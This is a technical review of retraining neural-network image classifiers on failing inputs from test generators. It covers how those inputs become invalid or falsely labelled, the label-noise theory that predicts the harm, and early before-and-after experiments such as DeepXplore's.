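# Retraining neural networks on generated failing inputs, and the effect of invalid inputs

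## How models are retrained on generated failures, and what makes an input invalid

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or handwritten digits, into classes. Developers train it by showing it many examples, each labeled with the right class, and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match the labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. A network that scores 99% on a test set may still fail on a slightly darker or blurrier copy of an image it classifies correctly. Test generators are programs that search for such failures automatically, usually by altering images that the network gets right. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traces one branch of this research back to 2017 and reviews 89 papers on it.

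The failures a generator produces can be added to the training data and the network trained again, in the hope that it learns to handle them, much as a bug report leads to a fix in ordinary software. But ordinary software can reject invalid input, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number, while a network has no such check. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that a classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal for a picture of a car. A generator can therefore distort an image until it shows nothing recognizable, or shows a different class, and the procedure will still record a failure and use it for retraining.

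### The retraining loop

The loop begins with seeds, which are inputs that the network already classifies correctly, because a misclassified input is a failure without any search. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) uses every correctly classified image in the test set as a seed, whereas earlier tools drew a random subset. Taking seeds from the test set risks seed leakage, which means retraining on altered copies of the same images later used to measure accuracy.

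The generator then alters the seeds. In Vekariya and colleagues' setup, it changes brightness or contrast, or adds fog, rain or blur. The tester runs each altered image through the network and compares the output with an expected one. But nobody has labelled the new image, so there is no recorded right answer, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem. Almost all generators reuse the seed's label, on the assumption that a small alteration leaves the class unchanged. Images on which the output differs from that label count as failures and enter the training data with the seed's label.

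In symbols, let x₁ to xₙ be the original training images, y₁ to yₙ their labels, and f_θ the network with parameters θ. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the output departs from the label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

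L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Now add m failing inputs x̃₁ to x̃ₘ, and write s(j) for the seed from which the generator made x̃ⱼ. The quantity to minimise becomes:

L⁺(θ) = (1/(n+m)) · ( Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f_θ(x̃ⱼ), y_s(j)) )

This loss is a weighted average of the old loss and the loss on the generated images, with weight m/(n+m) on the latter. A developer can minimise it from scratch, starting from random parameters, or fine-tune by running a few more passes from the existing parameters. Fine-tuning on the failures alone takes even less computation, but it leaves out the old loss, so only the starting point and the short run help preserve what the network learned before.

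The second sum uses the seed's label even when the altered image shows something else. If the generator opens the loop of a handwritten 9 until it reads as a 4, the extra term trains the network to raise the probability of "9" on a picture of a 4.

Such cases are more common among the failures than among altered images in general, because the loop discards every image that the network assigns to the seed's class. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 altered digits have really changed class, and the network recognises 99% of all the images correctly. It names the new class for practically all of the 20, and each of these correct answers counts as a failure because it differs from the seed's label. It also makes about ten real mistakes among the other 980 images, so about two thirds of the failures are images that the network classified correctly. This share rises as the network improves. Riccio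 and Tonella report something similar from an earlier experiment of theirs, in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was of high quality.

### Three families of generator

In ordinary software testing, fuzzing means running a program on mutated inputs and favouring those that reach code not yet run. Coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks replaces lines of code with a coverage criterion. The oldest criterion, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. K-multisection coverage is finer. It divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into k bins and counts the bins that the tests reach, while boundary coverage counts values outside that range. Rather than treating neurons one at a time, newer criteria measure how far an input lies from the training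 data in the network's internal representation. The fuzzer picks an input, called a seed, from a queue, mutates it, and uses the change in coverage to choose what to mutate next. The failures it collects may come from only a few seeds. Vekariya and colleagues found that only 7% of the available seeds contributed any failure under the seed-selection rule of TensorFuzz, a well-known tool, compared with 65% under DeepHunter's rule and 78% under their own. Coverage guidance also does not keep the inputs valid. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) compared the coverage of valid and invalid inputs across eight networks, three generators and four criteria, and found that the invalid inputs achieved at least as much coverage in 72% of the comparisons.

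Gradient-based attacks replace trial and error with calculus. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in that direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step it moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit, an operation written Π:

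xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(xₜ), y)) )

When ε is small, say 8 of the 255 brightness steps in a photograph, a person can barely see the difference, so the seed's label is nearly always still correct. However, this method finds only a narrow kind of failure. Riccio and Tonella note that tools that alter pixels directly produce images more like the work of a malicious attacker than anything a camera would capture in the field, so these tools suit security testing better than functional testing.

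Generative models, the third family, learn to produce images from short lists of numbers called latent vectors. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress an image into such a vector and rebuild it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to produce images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a text prompt. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses all three in the same search procedure, which generates images from 25 latent vectors at a time. An image's score is the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The procedure keeps the ten vectors with the lowest scores, recombines them and adds random noise, using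 larger noise after a round without progress. It stops when a score falls below zero, which means the classifier has misclassified the image. Small changes to a latent vector can alter style, pose or shape, so the resulting images can differ from the starting image much more than any pixel attack would allow. With a GAN or a diffusion model, the starting image is itself synthetic, and its "true" label is only the class that the experimenters requested.

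Existing tools combine these approaches. DeepXplore and DLFuzz, two early and much-studied generators, follow gradients to increase neuron coverage as well as to cause errors. DeepConcolic uses symbolic execution, a technique for finding inputs that drive a program down a given path. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points of its strokes, and converts the drawing back to pixels.

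### What counts as invalid

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's own set of labels. The input must be recognisable but need not be realistic, so a digitally altered dog can look absurd and still be valid. A clear picture of a 4 labelled 9 is also valid by this definition, since anyone can recognise the 4. They track the false label separately, as a matter of label preservation. For retraining, a false label is a defect in the data whatever the image looks like, so it makes sense to call such inputs invalid too.

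An out-of-domain input is one that a person would not recognise as belonging to the task. Riccio and Tonella found examples among handwritten digits that DeepXplore had altered with its lighting operation, which turned some seeds almost entirely white or black. A label-changed input is recognisable but no longer matches the label it inherited from its seed, like the 9 that has become a 4. A format-invalid input breaks the rules of the data type itself. The digits in MNIST, the standard dataset of 70,000 handwritten numerals, are grids of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. An FGSM step of size 8 can lower a black background pixel from 0 to −8, which is outside this range, unless the program clips the result. The network will still process the number, and a person looking at the picture may not notice the error because display software often clips such values. A range check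 easily removes this defect, but identifying the other two kinds of invalid input requires a judgement about meaning.

Because human judgement is slow and expensive, testers often use a validator instead, an automatic check that accepts or rejects generated inputs. Most validators look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are statistically unlike the training data. Two common ones, DAIV and SelfOracle, train a VAE on the same images as the classifier and reject inputs that the VAE reconstructs poorly. DAIV sets its rejection threshold using a second dataset of irrelevant images, such as clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle sets its threshold using only the training data and a chosen false-alarm rate.

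Validators that check whether an image is statistically typical can reject valid images and accept invalid ones. Every MNIST image has a pure black background, so DLFuzz's faint noise makes a digit very unlikely under a VAE. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, DAIV accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, while people accepted all of those on which the two assessors of each image agreed. Images sampled from a learned distribution tend to pass a validator that checks for the same distribution. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, both validators accepted every generated image. People rejected 40% of those from Sinvad, a tool that perturbs latent vectors, as incoherent patchworks of realistic texture. Dola and colleagues also warn that a VAE trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles may assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to images like those it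 was trained on. None of these validators compares an image with its label, so a typical 1 labelled 5 passes.

Filtering retraining inputs by distribution can therefore remove strange but recognisable images, which are arguably the ones the original data lacked, and it lets through images with false labels.

### How common invalid inputs are

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three tasks: MNIST digits, house numbers from the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN), and ImageNet photographs. Each tool produced 100 failing inputs for each digit task. DeepJanus could not handle ImageNet, so the other four produced 20 each for that task. All seeds came from the class "5" in the digit tasks and "pizza" in ImageNet. The two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, accepted 84% of the inputs on average. They accepted every ImageNet input, and the published rates for the two digit tasks average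 about 76%. Riccio and Tonella also hired 220 crowdworkers, showed each image to two of them, and dropped the images on which the two disagreed.

People judged 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the SVHN images recognisable, but far fewer images kept their seed's label. On SVHN, only 38% of the recognisable images still showed the seed's digit. The table gives the SVHN percentages for each tool. The last column multiplies the two before it to estimate how much of the output a careful developer would want to train on.

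| Generator | SelfOracle accepts | People recognise | Of these, label still true | Recognisable and truly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 99 | 77 | 79 | 61 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 96 | 50 | 48 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 90 | 9 | 8 |
| Feature Perturbations | 100 | 81 | 46 | 37 |
| DeepJanus | 1 | 61 | 9 | 5 |

Sinvad is the most concerning tool because nine in ten of its SVHN images carry a false label, even though they look like house numbers to the validator and to people. The problem was milder on MNIST, where 58% of Sinvad's images kept a correct label, as did 54% of those from Feature Perturbations, which alters the early layers of a GAN. DLFuzz, which adds slight pixel noise, kept 99% of labels correct. These figures probably overstate label preservation a little, because ambiguous images were discarded, and on SVHN the assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images.

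Dola and colleagues had earlier reported a much higher rate of invalid inputs, 42% on average, when they tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on eight networks for MNIST and SVHN. The share depended heavily on the alteration. For the MNIST networks, more than 90% of inputs were invalid with DeepXplore's occlusion operation, which pastes a small patch onto the image, and less than 1% with its blackout operation. All of DeepConcolic's inputs were classified as invalid on both datasets. However, a VAE made these classifications, and nobody checked the images. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with another statistical model, PixelCNN++, the share of DLFuzz's MNIST inputs classified as invalid rose to 100% for all four networks, from under half for three of them and under 1% for the fourth. Human assessors later accepted nearly all of DLFuzz's MNIST inputs. The 42% is best read as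 a rate of out-of-distribution inputs, and it neither bounds nor estimates the rate of false labels.

Riccio and Tonella found that their two validators matched human judgement in 78% of cases. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) compared four validators with human labels on MNIST and on dashboard images from a driving dataset. Average accuracy ranged from 49% for PixelCNN++ on digits to 77% for DeepSVDD on driving scenes. DeepSVDD and DeepKNN, which measure distance in a network's feature space, generally did better than the validators that model pixels or rebuild images.

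These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most of the inputs were valid. In Zhang and colleagues' digit experiment, people accepted 84% of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have scored 84%, above the 72% of the best real one. On the driving images, accepting everything would have scored 75%, against 77% for DeepSVDD and at most 72% for the other validators. In Riccio and Tonella's data, it would have scored about 88%, against 78% for the validators. Accuracy is a crude measure here, because a developer worried about bad training data may be willing to discard good images to catch the bad ones. Still, these two studies give little evidence that an off-the-shelf distribution check reliably cleans a retraining set.

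Human judgements of validity also vary. Riccio and Tonella report that people accepted 100% of Sinvad's MNIST images as valid, while Zhang and colleagues report 52% for the same tool and dataset. The two teams tested different networks, and Zhang and colleagues settled disagreements with a third vote instead of dropping the image, but neither difference obviously explains a gap this large.

Checks that compare the altered image with its original do better. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) compute 13 measures of similarity between the two pictures, train a small classifier on them, and send the pairs it is unsure about to a person. Their average accuracy was 97%. A person had to label about a fifth of a company's images of power-grid equipment to reach 96% accuracy, and about half of a public set of altered photographs. Of the power-grid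 images, to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow, 54.2% were valid, compared with 80.7% of the public photographs, which had simpler changes such as added frost or altered contrast.

The share of failures that are valid varies most for generative models. Maryam and colleagues asked 364 people to assess failures from their VAE, GAN and diffusion generators. With large search steps on house numbers, the diffusion model produced 95 failures. The assessors agreed that 22 of them showed a digit and 4 showed the right one. With the same step setting and "pizza" as the class, all 73 of its failures were recognisable and 63 were still pizza. A generator's settings matter as much as its type. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), a small study with two assessors, reports that they accepted 11 of 25 MNIST failures (44%) when the latent vectors could range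 widely, and up to 80% under a tighter constraint. These rates are all for images; a generator that swaps words in a sentence can spoil the sentence's meaning in other ways.

### Four measures of success

Developers can measure a retrained network on four kinds of data, and the results can differ. Clean accuracy is measured on ordinary, unaltered test data and shows whether retraining has damaged what the network could already do. Same-generator accuracy is measured on unseen inputs from the generator that supplied the retraining data. Vekariya and colleagues report these as "model stability" and "generalization robustness". The second name is too broad, because the held-out images come from the same fuzzing process as the ones added to training. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) similarly sets aside a random 10% of each generated set for evaluation and draws the retraining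 data from the other 90%.

Same-generator accuracy is also less reliable when labels are false, because the held-out images inherit their labels in the same way as the added ones. On Riccio and Tonella's recognisable SVHN images, a classifier that always agreed with the human assessors would score 38%. A network can raise its score by learning the false labels, and this would be counted as a repair.

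A retrained network's accuracy is harder to inflate when it is measured on failures from a generator not used in retraining. Adapting to one program's fog filter during fine-tuning does not help a network on GAN-generated images unless it has also learned something more general. But both generators may alter the same seed inputs and make the same assumption about labels, so the second set of failures needs its own validity check.

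The last measure is accuracy on naturally shifted data, meaning real inputs collected under conditions that differ from those of the training set. The company that supplied the power-grid images to Ghobari and colleagues added synthetic snow to photographs from South Korea to prepare its system for Canada. A network retrained on such pictures would be tested on real photographs of Canadian equipment in winter. This measure comes closest to what a user cares about, but it requires someone to collect and label new data, which is the work that test generators are meant to avoid.

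## What theory predicts when invalid inputs join the training data

Retraining minimises a weighted average of two losses, with weight λ = m/(n+m) on the m generated images and 1−λ on the n original ones. The effect of the generated images depends mostly on where they lie relative to the real ones. Some invalid inputs cause trouble only because real networks are limited, while others would change even a perfect learner's answer.

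### The best classifier for mixed data

Suppose for now that data are plentiful and that the network can represent any function of an image. Let p(x) be the density of real images at x, meaning how common such images are, and let P(y|x) be the probability that a real image at x belongs to class y. Let q(x) be the density of generated images, and Q(y|x) the probability that a generated image at x carries the label y. A network this flexible can set its output at each x separately, and the cross-entropy there is smallest when the output matches the proportions of the labels in the training data:

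f(y|x) = (1 − w(x)) · P(y|x) + w(x) · Q(y|x)

w(x) = λ·q(x) / ( (1−λ)·p(x) + λ·q(x) )

Here w(x) is the generator's share of the training images near x. It can differ greatly from λ, the generator's share of the whole training set, because most of the generated images may fall in a small area.

The network predicts the class with the largest f. Where no generated images lie near x, w(x) is zero and the prediction stays the same. Where the generated images carry true labels, Q equals P and the prediction also stays the same, however many there are. Where they carry a false label, the prediction changes once that label is more common around x than the true one.

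### Out-of-domain inputs

When a lighting operation turns a digit completely white, the image no longer resembles any real digit. w(x) is therefore zero for every real digit, and the best output for each real digit stays the same whatever label the white image carries. *Open-Sampling* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for images from outside the task whose labels are uniformly random. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) has a similar proof for training that pushes the network towards equal confidence in every class on such images.

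Any harm must therefore come from the limits of real networks, which can cause it in at least three ways. The first is limited capacity, since a network that uses parameters to fit white squares has fewer left for digits. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that reaching the best validation accuracy on MNIST required a larger network when the training data included noise examples. Wei and colleagues likewise warn that fitting many out-of-domain images can use up too much of the network's capacity and slow its training.

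Even a network with ample capacity uses the same weights to process white squares and real digits, so a change that raises the probability of "5" on the squares may also raise it slightly on digits. These effects largely cancel if the squares carry random labels, but add up if they all carry the same label. Wei and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in which some classes were rare. When they added unrelated images and gave them all the label of one rare class, test accuracy fell. Seeds from a single class, such as those in Riccio and Tonella's experiment, also produce this less favourable kind of data, because every failure inherits the same label.

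Invalid inputs can also do harm through batch normalisation, a common component of image networks. During training, it rescales each internal feature using that feature's mean and variance over the current batch, and at test time it uses running averages of those statistics. A few extremely bright images in each batch can shift the averages, so the network rescales ordinary digits wrongly. For this reason, some researchers who train on adversarial examples keep separate normalisation statistics for them.

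The evidence suggests that these effects are small when the added inputs are very different from the task's data and larger when they resemble it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) diluted CIFAR-10 with three kinds of randomly labelled images. White noise did not lower accuracy at any ratio they tried. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, lowered it about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did. A person would judge a photograph from a class outside the task to be out of domain, but it shares edges, textures and shapes with the real data, so the network may represent it similarly. The assumption of no overlap therefore has to hold in the network's representations, not only in human judgement.

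Out-of-domain data can even help a little. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that when there were few real examples, adding unrelated ones first lowered error on the real task and then raised it. The effect weakened or vanished as the number of real examples grew. Developers usually add a few thousand failures to a much larger dataset, so the out-of-domain ones are unlikely to help or hurt much.

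### Label-changed inputs: a worked example

Adding 6,000 failing inputs to 60,000 clean images, the size of MNIST's training set, gives 66,000 images. If 2,400 of the failing inputs are label-changed, they make up 3.6% of the total, which sounds tolerable.

Suppose that all 2,400 are pictures of a 4 labeled 9, and that they lie among 1,500 real 4s of similar shape. In that region, 2,400 of the 3,900 labels, or 62%, are false. The best output for such an image therefore assigns 62% probability to 9, and the prediction changes from 4 to 9. The 1,500 real images are 2.5% of the clean data, so up to 2.5 points of clean accuracy are at risk. If the same 2,400 false labels were spread evenly over all 60,000 clean images, about 60 would fall in this region, making up under 4% of its labels. The true label would keep its majority everywhere, and no prediction would change.

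The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The test set contains this style of 4 as often as the training set does, and the network classified these images correctly before retraining.
- Every image has the same weight in the loss, and the network follows the local majority.
- The false labels agree. If they were split equally among "9", "7" and "1", each would have 800 images, and the 1,500 true labels would still be the most common.
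- None of the 3,600 other additions lies in the region. If 900 correctly labelled ones did, true and false labels would be tied.
- The network cannot tell generated 4s from real ones. If the generator leaves a faint trace, a flexible network can learn to answer "9" only when the trace is present.

The last assumption matters most for interpreting experiments, because a network that learns the trace will score well on new images from the same generator and keep its clean accuracy without learning anything useful about digits.

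The loss from 2,400 false labels could exceed 2.5 points. If the false labels barely outnumbered the true ones wherever they fell, they could flip the predictions on almost 2,400 clean images, a loss of 4 points. A classifier that is right about every clean image and every correctly labelled addition makes 2,400 training errors, all on the false labels, so any classifier with fewer training errors must get fewer than 2,400 clean images wrong. The loss therefore cannot exceed the number of false labels divided by the number of clean images. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) gives a matching lower bound, showing that when false labels can depend on the image, no learning method can guarantee a loss smaller than an amount proportional to the noise level.

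This ceiling applies to errors on the training images. A network trained on cross-entropy may do worse on new images. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) constructs a case where an adversary can use a fairly modest number of poisoned examples to make error minimisation produce a catastrophically bad classifier. The images from a test generator are not random, though they are not chosen to do that kind of damage.

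### Why networks tolerate evenly spread false labels

Research on label noise can seem like strong evidence that 3.6% false labels do not matter. Rolnick and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network still classified over 90% of MNIST test images correctly. CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels per clean one. They suggest that, within a training batch, updates from random labels roughly cancel while updates from correct labels add up.

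A little algebra shows why random errors are so mild. Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability η, whatever the image. A classifier with true error rate R appears to be wrong on a share R(1−η) + (1−R)η of the noisy data, which simplifies to:

R_noisy = η + (1 − 2η) · R

If η is below one half, a classifier with a lower R also has a lower R_noisy, so the best classifier on the noisy data is also the best on clean data. Diochnos calls this preserving the order of the hypotheses, and *Label Noise* (2024) calls it "immunity" when a learner can safely ignore the noise. With more classes the limit is higher. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the noise probability is below (K−1)/K for K classes, which is 90% for ten classes.

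These results depend on the noise being unrelated to the individual image. Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favoured particular wrong classes, and accuracy stayed high until the most common false label was nearly as common as the correct one. But in all their mislabelling experiments, the false label could depend only on the class, not on the image itself. They explicitly assume that the errors come from a random process, not an adversary. A search that keeps only the images a network "fails" on violates that assumption.

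Even random noise can sometimes reduce accuracy. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) studies networks trained until they fit every training label, including the false ones. When the researchers mislabelled one class as another with some probability, the network made the same confusion on test images at about the same rate. A network trained that long on the worked example might lose close to 4 points even if the false labels were evenly spread. The claim that evenly spread false labels change no predictions therefore also depends on stopping training before the network has memorised them.

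### What happens when the false labels are concentrated

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, tested concentration directly. They found that a network's output for a test image resembles the distribution of labels among the training images closest to it in the network's internal representation. The network therefore tends to predict the most common label in that neighbourhood, as the worked example assumes. They then falsified 20% of the labels in MNIST in two ways. When the false labels were random, accuracy stayed near 100%. When they divided each class into clusters of similar images and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80%, roughly the share of images whose neighbourhoods were still clean.

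The experiment is harsher than retraining because it replaced true labels, leaving none in the affected clusters. Retraining adds false labels beside the true ones, so the false labels have to outnumber the true ones locally. The experiment shows that concentration can matter as much as quantity, but not how often generated images form a local majority.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, worked out the limits for several kinds of noise. For uniform noise, the tipping point is again (c−1)/c for c classes. If all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, it falls to 50%. When the noise depends on the image, accuracy can drop at much lower noise levels. In their simulations with two-dimensional data, the worst arrangement of noise lowered accuracy significantly at 10% to 20% noise.

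The worst arrangement puts the false labels on images that are clearly typical of their class, far from the true class boundary, where they can create a new boundary in the wrong place. False labels close to the true boundary did less damage at the same noise level. On CIFAR-10, Oyen and colleagues tested four training methods meant to cope with false labels, comparing noise that depended only on the class with noise that depended on the image. With 40% of labels false and two possible wrong classes, all four methods lost 2 to 8 points more under image-dependent noise. With 20% false, the difference was at most about 2 points in either direction. The theory gives a reason to worry about concentrated false labels, but these experiments give less reason to expect large losses when only 3.6% of labels are false.

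In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) studied how image changes produce false labels by distorting images step by step and having a group of classifiers label the results. Two established methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways that did not appear when a similar share of false labels came from unreliable labellers instead.

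### Why failures cluster near class boundaries

A generator usually finds a failure by altering an image until the network's answer changes, and many generators stop there. The search that Maryam and colleagues use ends just past the network's decision boundary, where its preferred class changes. A pixel attack with a small limit ε can succeed only if that boundary lies within ε of the seed image. Both methods therefore collect images close to the boundary.

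The network's boundary differs from the true boundary between classes, where a person's answer would change. A failure that lies between the two is a real mistake with a correct label. A label-changed input has crossed the true boundary, often only just. Islam and colleagues show that ordinary distortions can cause this. As they add random black and white pixels to a 5, its gaps gradually fill until it looks like an 8. Another kind of noise thickens the strokes of a 4 and closes its open top, turning it into a 9. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) makes the related point that people and models both find examples near a boundary ambiguous, so those examples are more likely to be mislabelled.

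The retraining loop adds the 5 that has become an 8 to the training data, alongside the real 8s, but keeps its label as 5. The same operation will distort many 5s in a similar way, so the results are likely to resemble each other and carry the same false label, which are two conditions of the worked example. These mislabeled inputs are even more concentrated when a fuzzer generates most of its failures from a few seeds.

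The damage depends on how many real images lie near the falsely labeled ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) notes that when two classes are easy to distinguish, only a limited fraction of examples should lie very close to the boundary. A few hundred false labels can easily form a majority there, but they affect few clean images. Deeper inside a class, clean images are more numerous and harder to outnumber, and misclassifying them lowers accuracy more. The 1,500 images in the worked example would be about a quarter of the 4s in MNIST's training set. That is a lot for the edge of a class in a task where networks exceed 99% accuracy, so 2.5 points is probably pessimistic for MNIST. It is more plausible for a task whose classes overlap, or for a generator that changes labels as often as Sinvad did on house numbers.

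### When correctly labelled inputs also lower accuracy

According to the mixture formula, adding images with true labels cannot hurt if data is unlimited. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that with limited data, adding correctly labeled examples can raise the error on ordinary inputs.

They prove this for linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. In their smallest example, the true rule is y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, and the training data consist of the single point (0, 0, 1). This point determines θ₃ but not θ₁ or θ₂. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, so it sets θ₁ and θ₂ to zero.

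Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, θ₁ + θ₂, determines the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each weight half. If the true weights are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the estimates move from 0 and 0 to ½ and ½. The first estimate improves, but the second was correct before and is now wrong.

Whether this raises the overall error depends on how much each input varies in ordinary data. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average squares of x₁ and x₂, and assume the two inputs are uncorrelated. The average squared error was v₁ before the addition and is (v₁ + v₂)/4 after it, so it rises whenever v₂ is more than three times v₁. With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10, it goes from 1 to 2.75. For any true weights whose sum is positive, the condition for the error to rise is:

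v₂ · (θ₁ − 3θ₂) > v₁ · (3θ₁ − θ₂)

Added data does harm when it makes the learner use an input feature that has little to do with the answer but varies a lot in ordinary data. Raghunathan and colleagues also show that the error cannot rise if the features are uncorrelated and all vary equally, or if the original and added data together determine every weight. Adding a single point is safe too if it lies along one of the main axes of variation in the data.

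Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks, which are far from linear. Training on adversarial changes of up to 8 brightness steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The gap between adversarial and standard training shrank as they added training images, which is consistent with limited data being the cause. Adding random rotations and shifts instead raised accuracy on ordinary images slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1%, so the kind of alteration matters. This explanation assumes that the altered images keep their true class, but even a change within the pixel limit can alter it.

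Their remedy is robust self-training. A normally trained network labels a large pool of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains on both the original and the newly labelled images, in their ordinary and altered forms. They prove that, for noiseless linear regression, this never raises the ordinary error above that of the first model. With 500,000 extra photographs, adversarial training reached 91.8% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which recovers about half of the lost accuracy.

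A fall in clean accuracy after retraining therefore does not prove that the added inputs were invalid. To separate the two causes, an experiment has to compare retraining on the full set of failures with retraining on the same number of valid failures.

### Testable predictions

When the same number of inputs is added, label-changed inputs should reduce clean accuracy more than out-of-domain ones. Out-of-domain inputs should do less damage in a larger network, or if their labels are random instead of inherited from one class. Label-changed inputs should make the network confuse particular classes. For example, if distorted 9s now look like 4s but keep the label 9, the retrained network should misclassify real 4s as 9s, while its accuracy on most other digits stays the same. Average accuracy can hide this, so experimenters need to report results for each class.

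Concentration could be tested directly by replacing the label-changed images with the same number of randomly mislabelled ones. If the local-majority account is right, the random ones should do much less harm, provided that training stops before the network memorises them. The ceiling provides a second check. With 2,400 false labels and 60,000 clean images, a drop in accuracy much larger than 4 points must have some other cause, such as a loss of information learned earlier, a poorly chosen learning rate or the effect that Raghunathan and colleagues describe. If that effect is responsible, the drop should shrink as the clean dataset grows, even when every added image is valid.

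Fine-tuning on failures alone should be the riskiest procedure. Here λ is 1, so the loss includes no clean images to offset the false labels, and even a few hundred false labels can form a local majority. Accuracy on images from the same generator should still rise, while agreement with human labels on those images should fall.

The theory does not predict how large these effects are in practice. It has no fixed definition of a region, because a network's internal representation determines which images are close together, and retraining changes that representation. The mixture formula describes the end of training with unlimited data, but developers often stop fine-tuning after a few passes. The formula also treats true labels as harmless and uninformative where the ideal output is already correct, so it does not estimate how much valid failures might help on failures from another generator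 or on naturally occurring hard inputs.

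## Before-and-after experiments by the authors of test generators

Most of the evidence that retraining works comes from the papers that introduced the generators. The researchers measure a network's accuracy before and after retraining it on images from their generator. They differ so much in which images they add, what they compare the retrained network with, and which data they test it on that a 3% gain in one paper cannot be compared directly with a 67% gain in another.

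### Early experiments with digits and steering

DeepXplore looks for images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. It starts from an image x that all of them assign to class c, picks one network j at random, and alters the image step by step to raise this quantity:

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − a · Fⱼ(x)[c] + b · hₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, hₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated, and a and b are fixed weights. The first term keeps the other networks predicting class c, the second steers network j toward a different prediction, and the third raises neuron coverage.

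Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) added 100 images generated by their tool, DeepXplore, to MNIST's 60,000 training images and trained three small networks for five more passes through the data. For comparison, they instead added the same number of adversarial examples or randomly selected images. The DeepXplore images raised accuracy by 1–3% more on average than either alternative.

The 100 images were labelled by a majority vote of the networks, not by hand, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be right. Unlike copying the seed's label, a vote can in principle correct the label when an alteration changes the class. But the search is designed to change one network's prediction while keeping the others at c, the class that the networks gave the seed, so with three networks the majority will usually still choose c.

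An extra three points would have been impossible on MNIST's test set, where the three networks scored 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96%. Either the networks started lower in this experiment, the percentages are relative, or the test data were different; Pei and colleagues do not say which test data they used. Their comparison does hold the number of added images constant, unlike many later experiments.

They also used the generator to find false labels in the training data. They relabelled 30% of MNIST's 9s as 1s, then trained one network on the polluted data and another on the clean data. They generated images that the clean network read as 9 and the polluted network read as 1, and looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images, but it required a network trained on clean data, which a developer with a polluted dataset would not have.

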